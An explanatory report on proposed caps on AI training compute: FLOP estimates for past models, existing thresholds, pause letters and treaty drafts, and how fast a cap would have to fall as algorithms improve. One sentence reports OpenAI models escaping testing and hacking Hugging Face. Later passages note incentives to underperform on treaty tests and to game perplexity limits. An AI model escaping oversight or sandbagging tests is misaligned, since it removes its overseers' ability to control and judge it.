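# Proposed caps on AI training compute: where they start, how they would be lowered, and how that compares with algorithmic progress

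## What is a compute cap, and why would it have to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train an AI model. Since 2023, open letters, campaign groups and research groups have proposed such caps, mostly as part of an international agreement, and mostly out of concern that much more capable AI systems would slip out of human control. A cap on computation would limit capability because, with a given method, more computation tends to produce a more capable model. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so under a fixed cap they could legally train more capable models every year. To hold capability roughly where it started, the cap would have to fall. Proposals differ on how fast it should fall and who should decide.

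### Counting the arithmetic

The chips that train AI models spend most of their time adding and multiplying numbers with a decimal point. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, and FLOP is the count of these operations. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the training compute of the whole run.

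Numbers this large are usually written as powers of ten. The number 10^25, which some documents print as 1e25, is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25, which is easy to forget when reading a list of proposals.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the usual point of comparison. Training it took an estimated 2×10^25 FLOP, or about ten or eleven weeks on 10,000 A100 chips at full rated speed, and longer in practice because chips run below that speed. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3×10^24. Outsiders can check that figure because DeepSeek published the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active for each token, 37 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per active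 parameter per token, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3×10^24. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used around a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computation, and it beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That was the largest run of 2025, and Epoch AI's overview still lists it as the largest known. The overview includes polling data from July 2026, but this entry may be out of date. Outsiders guess that the biggest models of 2026 used up to about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017, as the first models above 10^23 FLOP.

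| Training run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | above 10^23 | above 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2×10^25 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 3×10^24 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5×10^26 | 50 |
| Largest models of 2026 (informal estimate) | 2026 | about 1.3×10^27 | 130 |

Most of these numbers are less certain than they look. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, explains that Epoch AI grades its estimates by margin of error, which is a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the lowest. Even at the best grade, an estimate of 2×10^25 covers a range from 7×10^24 to 6×10^25, so the model could be above or below a cap of 10^25. Where developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's performance, such as its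 scores on standard tests. A regulator with access to the developer's own records would have much more accurate figures, but anyone who compares a proposed cap with past models has to accept this margin of error.

There is also some dispute about what to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it with smaller amounts of further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later stages usually add around 1% to the total and many companies repeat them on the same model. EU law counts everything up to deployment. The choice hardly matters for reporting duties, but it matters more for a cap, because the later refinements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite.

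### Forbidding a training run, or attaching duties to it

The FLOP figures in existing laws are regulated thresholds. A developer may train above them, but takes on duties by doing so.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a general-purpose model above that threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the threshold is unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online text of the provision as of 27 July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,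 block market access*, reports that the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the market. The power to restrict market access comes closest to a prohibition, but it applies to the sale of a model and is not tied to a particular size of training run.

The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers above it to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

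California's SB 53, which is in force, also uses a threshold of 10^26. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also focus on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 may get stricter, and OpenAI, which once opposed it, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the request came after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

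A count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) shows how much the difference matters. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 2 with more than 10^26. Their developers had broken no law, but if 10^25 FLOP had been a compute cap from the start, none of those 30 models could have existed in that form.

While a cap comes under pressure to fall, a threshold for duties comes under pressure to rise, because it catches more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Officials would have to supervise all of them, including many that no longer look dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, want the EU threshold to pick out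 the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and the burden on smaller companies and evidence that models of a given size are harmless as reasons to raise it.

A cap lacks most of the upward pressure because nobody has to supervise models that developers may not train. Evidence of harmlessness could still justify raising a cap, and its supporters would presumably accept that, but algorithmic progress is a constant reason to lower it. The Commission has a legal duty to adjust its threshold for algorithmic improvements "when necessary", but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. If the Commission adjusts too late, some capable models escape a set of duties for a while, whereas a late adjustment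 to a cap lets developers lawfully train the models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The following sections therefore leave out existing laws and compare only documents that would forbid training above a limit or that demand such a ban. Several of these documents also set a lower threshold, and training between that threshold and the cap needs a licence or monitoring.

### Why limit compute and not capability?

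The proposals' supporters worry about capability, but they would limit training compute because it can be known earlier. Evaluators can test a model only once it exists in some form, and by then the developer may already have built one that the limit was meant to prevent. A developer who has chosen the number of parameters and the amount of data can calculate the compute before training begins, as in the DeepSeek example above, and an inspector can track the running total during training.

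Compute can also be monitored. Ansari summarizes the usual argument that compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips; and quantifiable. Companies that rent out chips could confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model. Much of this is not yet done in practice. Ansari finds that the existing regimes all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. A treaty between rivals would need more than self-reported figures.

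The more serious objection is that compute is a rough proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, say they should serve as a first filter, and that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. A cap goes against that advice because it imposes the most drastic measure available based on the FLOP count alone. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain a lot from extra computation when answering, after training. Defenders of caps can reply that a crude limit set early is better than a precise one set after the model is built. That seems right if the danger is as large as the proposals assume, but much less clear if it is smaller.

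### How fast a cap has to fall

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor g, the efficiency rate. A model trained with C FLOP t years after the agreement starts then has an effective compute of C × g^t FLOP, meaning it is as capable as a model trained with that much compute on the first day.

Let C0 be the starting limit and C(t) the cap after t years. To hold effective compute at the cap constant, the agreement needs C(t) × g^t = C0, and so

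C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and training efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall to 3.3×10^24 FLOP after one year and to about 1.1×10^24 after two, roughly a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. If it stays at 10^25 instead, developers can, after two years, train models that would have needed 9×10^25 FLOP with the methods available at the start, more than four times what GPT-4 used. A model as capable as GPT-4 needs 2×10^25 FLOP at the start and is therefore illegal, but it fits under the unchanged cap in less than eight months.

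Many researchers give a halving time in place of a yearly rate, meaning the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. If that takes h months, there are 12/h halvings in a year, and so

g = 2^(12/h)

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every 9 months. That is the same thing as a halving time of 9 months, and it gives g = 2^(12/9), or about 2.5. Other measurements differ, some of them by a lot, and small differences in the halving time turn into large differences in the cap:

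| Halving time (months) | Efficiency rate g | Cap after two years, from 10^25 | Years until the cap is a tenth of its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2.5×10^24 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.6×10^24 | 2.5 |
| 7.6 | 3 | 1.1×10^24 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.3×10^23 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6×10^23 | 1.1 |

An agreement can also lower its cap at a different pace. If it divides the cap by d each year, where d is the decline rate, effective compute at the cap changes by a factor of g/d per year. With g = 3 and a cap that halves annually (d = 2), effective compute at the cap still grows by half each year. With a fixed cap, d = 1 and effective compute at the cap grows at the full rate g. Even a fixed cap would slow growth considerably. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. With g = 3, their effective compute has therefore grown about 15-fold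 a year, and a fixed cap would cut this to 3-fold for any developer already at the limit.

The formula uses one value of g for every developer, but developers keep their best methods to themselves and don't all have the same ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Two companies under the same cap could therefore have quite different capabilities, and a regulator who works from published methods will probably set the cap too high for the company that is ahead. The error compounds each year. If the agreement uses g = 2.5 and the true rate is 3, effective compute at the cap is about 2.5 times too high after five years. If the true rate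 is 5, it is 32 times too high.

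## What limits do pause letters and campaign demands set?

Of the seven best-known public demands for a halt or slowdown in AI training published between March 2023 and November 2026, only a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI sets its limit in FLOP, and that limit never falls. Two others include a limit that would fall as algorithms improve, but give no figure for it. The remaining four set limits on capability or time, or do not yet set a limit.

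### Three texts from 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter contains no FLOP figure and no provision for lowering a limit. It comes closest to a compute limit when it quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. Such a limit would still allow a developer to train a larger model every year.

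Nine days later, the institute answered the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it wrote that most researchers regard total training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not name a threshold, and any figure for GPT-4's training compute would have been an outside estimate because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

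The reply also changes the kind of limit. A fixed compute threshold gets looser as algorithms improve, whereas a limit on capability stays where it is. This difference matters a great deal for a pause that lasts years, but hardly at all over six months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in half a year, which is less than the margin of error in even the best outside estimates of a model's compute.

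Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also called for a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model, to be lowered over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not specify the starting limit, how fast it should fall or who would lower it.

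Yudkowsky also expected the moratorium to last. It took more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. A ceiling that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell to match a yearly tripling in algorithmic efficiency would be at 1.7×10^20 FLOP after ten years. A single A100 chip running at its full rated speed would reach that ceiling in just over six days. After twenty years, the same chip would reach the ceiling in nine seconds. Algorithms presumably cannot improve at that rate for that long, and nobody could enforce such a ceiling if they did. A falling ceiling can therefore sustain a moratorium for years, but one lasting several decades would need another measure as well, which may be why Yudkowsky also wanted to shut down the clusters.

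Later in 2023, another open letter, calling for an international AI treaty, made the same demand in more diplomatic language. The signatories want internationally upheld thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. "Threshold" most likely means a maximum here, because the stated aim is to prevent an unchecked escalation of capabilities, though the word often means the point where duties begin. The letter gives no figure for the thresholds. It also calls for a commission to monitor compliance, but doesn't specify whether the commission would lower the thresholds, how often they would be lowered, or by how much.

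### PauseAI's three triggers

The only one of these groups to commit itself to a number was PauseAI (2024). Its proposal is for a treaty, signed by all UN member states, under which nobody may train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". The version in force dates from 9 October 2024, and PauseAI's website still carried it unchanged in May 2026. A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three conditions:

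- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developer or a regulator would expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's (PauseAI does not specify whose expectation counts).

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. PauseAI also proposes a lower threshold, above which an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve new training runs. Its example is 1 billion parameters. A model that small, trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, would take about 9×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the cap, so the agency would have to review many applications.

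PauseAI does not explain why it chose 10^25 FLOP. The figure is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so a rule meant to stop systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have covered GPT-4 too. Perhaps PauseAI wanted a safety margin, or a round number. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but exceeding it only triggers duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists three other international proposals with FLOP thresholds, all lower than PauseAI's.

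Two months after PauseAI published this version, DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most tests with about a third of the permitted compute. If the factor of two was a safety margin, it was no longer enough. DeepSeek-V3 was below the FLOP trigger, so blocking it would have depended on the capability trigger.

The parameter trigger adds less to the FLOP trigger than it seems to. At six operations per active parameter per token, a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost nine times as much text. Any model of this type trained on a modern amount of data would hit the FLOP trigger anyway.

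The exception is a model that has many parameters but uses only a few of them at a time. A model with just over a trillion parameters, but only 37 billion active for each token like DeepSeek-V3, would need only 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train on DeepSeek-V3's data. PauseAI's proposed treaty would forbid this model if every parameter counts, but the model would stay below both numerical triggers if only active parameters count. The proposal does not specify which parameters to count, and a real treaty would have to specify this.

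PauseAI writes that the cost of training a model is falling exponentially because of better hardware and algorithms. It expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. But it gives no rate for this decline and does not propose lowering the cap in response. Instead, it suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of improvements to how finished models run. It also suggests they consider limiting advances in hardware, for example by restricting chip design or lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

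The limit on publication is meant to lower g, the efficiency rate. If g were 1, the cap could stay at 10^25 FLOP forever, but a ban on publication is unlikely to bring g close to 1.

 

A ban on publishing algorithmic improvements would mostly slow down the companies that copy published methods. The leading company already keeps its best methods secret, so it would keep improving under a fixed cap. PauseAI compares the ban to existing bans on illegal pornography, but an algorithmic idea can be short enough to pass on in conversation. Secrecy would also hide the progress that a regulator has to measure to set the cap.

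Limits on hardware affect the price of a FLOP, and so how many people could afford to break the rules and how easily inspectors could find them. They would help a great deal with enforcement, but they don't change g, so developers who obey the cap could still train more capable models every year.

### From a pause to "pacing"

The Future of Life Institute's next big demand was the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 (the institute's list of letters gives 22 September). The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts about 134,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls the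 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The statement gives no compute figure, so it has no cap to lower. It is narrower than the 2023 letter because it covers only superintelligence, but it is not limited to six months. It is also harder to apply than the letter, because anyone could compare a newer model with GPT-4 by running the same tests on both. No superintelligence exists to compare against, so a regulator would have to guess how close a given training run would come to producing one.

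In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for the means to set a limit later. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows what that means".

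In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he does not take pacing to mean halting training, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

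The November essay outlines legislation built on five principles, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, give evaluators employee-like access, and wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The fifth principle would block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. None of the five would cap compute. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

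A waiting period before the newest AI model can be used in research should slow algorithmic progress if AI models now find many of the improvements. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own first steps are a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to its next pretraining run. Lifland expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, is more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

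Lifland would prefer what the AI Futures Project calls an "AI R&D compute cap". In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting a company to spending, say, 15% of its compute on research into new capabilities. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. The name can be confusing because the cap limits a share of the company's compute. It sets no fixed FLOP ceiling on any one training run, and the permitted amount grows whenever the company buys more chips.

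| Text | Date | What it limits | Lowering provision | Efficiency assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least 6 months | None | None |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | March 2023 | Training compute, no figure | Ceiling moves down over the years | Algorithms improve, no rate |
| AI treaty letter | 2023 | Training compute, no figure | A procedure, no details | Algorithms improve, no rate |
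| PauseAI | October 2024 | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4 | None | Training costs fall exponentially, no rate |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Nothing yet; requests tools | None | None in the request |
| Amodei, outline of legislation | November 2026 | Use of new models in AI research for 60 to 90 days; models above capability thresholds | No cap to lower; an agency may lengthen the wait | AI speeds up AI research |

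### What "more powerful than GPT-4" gains and loses

A limit on capability accounts for better algorithms automatically. If a developer matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, the new model is allowed or prohibited just as GPT-4 is, and nobody has to estimate g, negotiate a decline rate or reopen the treaty every year. A capability limit also covers gains from refinement after pre-training and from extra computation when a model answers, which a cap on pre-training compute does not.

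Under a capability trigger, nobody can be sure in advance whether a training run is legal, because a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. A developer that wants to go ahead has an incentive to forecast low. According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that its capability trigger may be hard to enforce.

Testing the finished model also has problems. A model might beat GPT-4 at programming but lose to it at translation, so a treaty would need an agreed list of tests and a rule for combining the scores. Developers would then have a motive to make their models do badly on those tests. Later refinement can also add a lot of capability, so a model that was legal when its training ended might be illegal a year later, with no new training run for an inspector to notice.

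PauseAI's combination of triggers makes sense at first. Inspectors can check the FLOP count, and the capability trigger covers the unusually efficient model that stays under the FLOP limit. But because that limit never falls, each year more of the models that surpass GPT-4 need less than 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty comes to depend on the trigger that is hardest to enforce. A provision for lowering the limit would have let inspectors keep catching most of these models by their FLOP count.

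OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested an intermediate option, with common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. A developer can track it during training and stop at an agreed value, and better pre-training algorithms would not loosen the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but less good than other ways of pacing. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses advances made outside pre-training. A developer could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, whose high perplexity on ordinary text would make it look weak.

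## What did the first treaty drafts of 2023 propose?

The open letters of 2023 did not specify numbers or procedures, but a few proposals that year did. Two treaty drafts would have capped companies' training runs at 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP, well below GPT-4's estimated 2×10^25. A third proposal has no starting figure, but it has the most elaborate method for raising and lowering a cap.

### A ban on training, possession and use

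Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, also of ControlAI, published a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in November 2023. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains the full text. Under Article II, states would prohibit AI systems above a compute cap, called the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits.

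The cap is a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The ban on models above it covers training, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for both civilian and military purposes, with no exception for existing models. If the treaty had entered into force in November 2023, running or even keeping GPT-4 would have become illegal in every state that had ratified it. So Miotti and Wasil wanted to move the frontier back to roughly where it had been before GPT-4.

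The Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP is very low. A single A100 chip running at full rated speed would reach it in 37 days. AlphaGo Zero exceeded it at least a hundredfold in 2017, and the draft, unlike PauseAI's proposal, has no exemption for narrow systems. Training between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP is legal with safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues give 10^21 as Miotti and Wasil's figure when they compare treaty proposals, which can make the draft look a thousand times stricter than it is.

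Article I of the draft also defines FLOP too narrowly, as 32-bit operations, in which the chip stores each number in 32 binary digits. Developers do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer because it is faster, and the A100's rating of 312 trillion FLOP/s is a 16-bit figure. Read literally, this definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. This is surely an oversight and would be easy to fix, but a developer's lawyers could use it to argue that a training run falls under the cap.

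### Who could lower the Moratorium Threshold

Miotti writes in the summary preceding the treaty that the thresholds are imperfect and will need to come down as algorithms improve. The binding articles are weaker. Article III requires states to meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. It says that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, partly because of new prompting techniques. But it sets no rate or formula for lowering the threshold, and it doesn't specify what majority could change it. The draft also has no article on amendments. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state with a large AI industry could probably keep the old limit while others lowered theirs.

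Article VI would give an international agency the power to adjust both thresholds. The agency would not exist when the treaty enters into force, because the states promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. Until it exists, the states could adjust the thresholds only at their yearly conference, which may be too slow. Once created, the agency could presumably lower the cap between conferences. It could also remove the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI.

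Article II also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, whatever their training compute. This resembles PauseAI's capability trigger, but applies at a much higher level of capability. Unless someone declares a model highly dangerous, only the FLOP cap restricts systems between GPT-4 and human-level AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the states never lower the cap, a developer could lawfully match GPT-4 after about 2.7 years. Under PauseAI's higher cap, it could do so in less than eight months, roughly two years sooner.

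Miotti revised the paper in September 2025 and is the only author named on the new version, which keeps the same thresholds, yearly review and agency. By then xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 500 times the compute that the treaty would allow. Keeping the limit at 10^24 FLOP also loosened the proposal, because algorithms had become more efficient. If their efficiency tripled each year, that much compute could train about as capable a model in September 2025 as 7.5×10^24 FLOP could in November 2023.

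### One consortium above the cap

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommend the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, but unlike the draft treaty, they would let one body, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), train larger models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) They describe 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022 with an older model than GPT-4. Companies could therefore have kept making products somewhat like the first ChatGPT.

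Several reasons for the figure appear in Miotti's revised *Taking control*:

- GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and AI systems already match people on a variety of intellectual tasks.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028.
- New techniques keep making AI more powerful at a given level of compute.
- The vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP.

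These reasons support a low cap, but they would support 10^23 or 3×10^24 about as well. The passage also mistakenly swaps the two risks. Miotti warns that too low a threshold could let someone develop AGI outside MAGIC, and that too high a threshold would delay safe work.

MAGIC would choose the starting limit and update it. This is a conflict of interest, since MAGIC would have a monopoly on all training above the limit, and the companies it shut out would surely complain. But MAGIC's interest in a low limit might help the cap fall on time, whereas governments setting it at a yearly conference would hear mostly from companies that want it left unchanged.

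*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an earlier paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes the consortium in more detail. It proposes a single, highly secure facility. Member states would require cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to block anyone else's training run above 10^24 FLOP. The paper acknowledges that a compute limit may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. It proposes that MAGIC lower the limit over time, but gives no rate.

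Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that researchers at MAGIC might find a way to get the same capability out of a smaller model. If that method spread beyond MAGIC, other developers could apply it to their largest models. The consortium would have raised the efficiency rate for the companies that its cap is supposed to hold back. The paper therefore proposes that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

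One reader of the draft treaty and *Taking control* objected that any exemption defeats the cap. The reader argued that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, including MAGIC, the exempt international laboratory. If exceeding the limit is harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If exceeding it might be catastrophic, MAGIC must not do so either. The reader also thought that people can accept a ban with no exceptions, but can't be persuaded that something is too dangerous to build if a more responsible group is then allowed to build it.

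Miotti and Wasil do not seem to have replied directly, but the MAGIC paper, which came out before the objection, partly answers it. MAGIC would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build one that was equally capable and provably safe. It would scale up slowly, and only after it had succeeded. If it could not prove its models safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

 

This answers the objection up to about GPT-4's level. Companies had already trained models between 10^24 and 2×10^25 FLOP without a catastrophe, so MAGIC could work in that range at little risk. There would still be a reason to keep companies out, because they would keep competing to build something larger. The objection holds beyond GPT-4's level, because only MAGIC's own judgement would stop it from going too far, and Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show that systems above that level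 are safe.

### A ceiling for the laboratory too

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation deals with this problem by limiting the laboratory as well. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also research safety and alignment. Bilge published the blueprint in 2023, and Miotti and Wasil's draft borrows some of its principles. He later wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti and two others.

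For companies, this is a cap at one two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute, roughly the level at which PauseAI would only begin to require approval for new training runs. The upper limit is 25% above the estimate for GPT-4, a difference much smaller than the margin of error, so the limit is effectively about GPT-4's level. Bilge therefore seems to have wanted to stop companies from doing any large-scale training, and to let one shared laboratory study the best kind of model then available without going much further.

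Both limits would have to fall to keep that arrangement in place. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and the limits stayed the same, companies could match GPT-4 after 4.8 years. After two years, the laboratory could train a model that would have needed 2.25×10^26 FLOP at the start, about eleven times GPT-4's compute.

Scholefield and colleagues do not describe a provision for lowering the compute cap in Bilge's treaty. They write that proposals generally expect periodic revision, and their example is Miotti and Wasil's Geneva conference. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, a 2023 letter, calls for a procedure for lowering the thresholds. Like Bilge's treaty, it pairs compute thresholds with a joint laboratory, but it is a separate document and is not evidence that Bilge's treaty contains such a procedure.

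### A limit that rises every day

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a limit with two thresholds that would rise slightly every day. During any training run above the Frontier Threshold, independent inspectors would oversee the work, test the model for dangerous capabilities, and be able to pause the run. Training above the Horizon Threshold would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an international expert board found the developer's safety case convincing and every party to the rules agreed to an exception.

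Dalrymple wanted the limit to rise so that capabilities wouldn't jump suddenly when a pause ends. Suppose a fixed cap lasts three years, and chip production grows enough that developers could otherwise have increased their training compute 5-fold a year. On the day the cap ends, they could train a model with 125 times the compute the cap had allowed. Nobody would have seen how models trained with intermediate amounts of compute behave. If the limit rose in small steps instead, researchers and inspectors would encounter each new level of capability shortly after the previous one.

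How well this works depends on how fast the cap rises, and Dalrymple gives no rate. At 0.11% a day, the cap would grow 1.5-fold a year, or about 3.4-fold over three years. If the rules then ended, developers could still suddenly increase their training compute 37-fold. So either the cap has to stay fairly close to the compute developers could use without it, or the rules have to remain in force indefinitely.

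The limits would also fall whenever somebody discovered a more efficient way to train. The expert board would vote on each reduction in a formal but very rapid procedure. Let r be the factor by which the schedule raises the limit each year, and g the efficiency rate as before. If the board's votes exactly cancel algorithmic progress, the limit after t years is

C(t) = C0 × (r/g)^t

and effective compute at the limit grows by a factor of r each year. With r = 1.5 and g = 3, the limit would halve every year in spite of the daily rises, while effective compute at the limit grew by half. The schedule would then control how fast capability may grow, and the board would only have to keep up with the algorithms.

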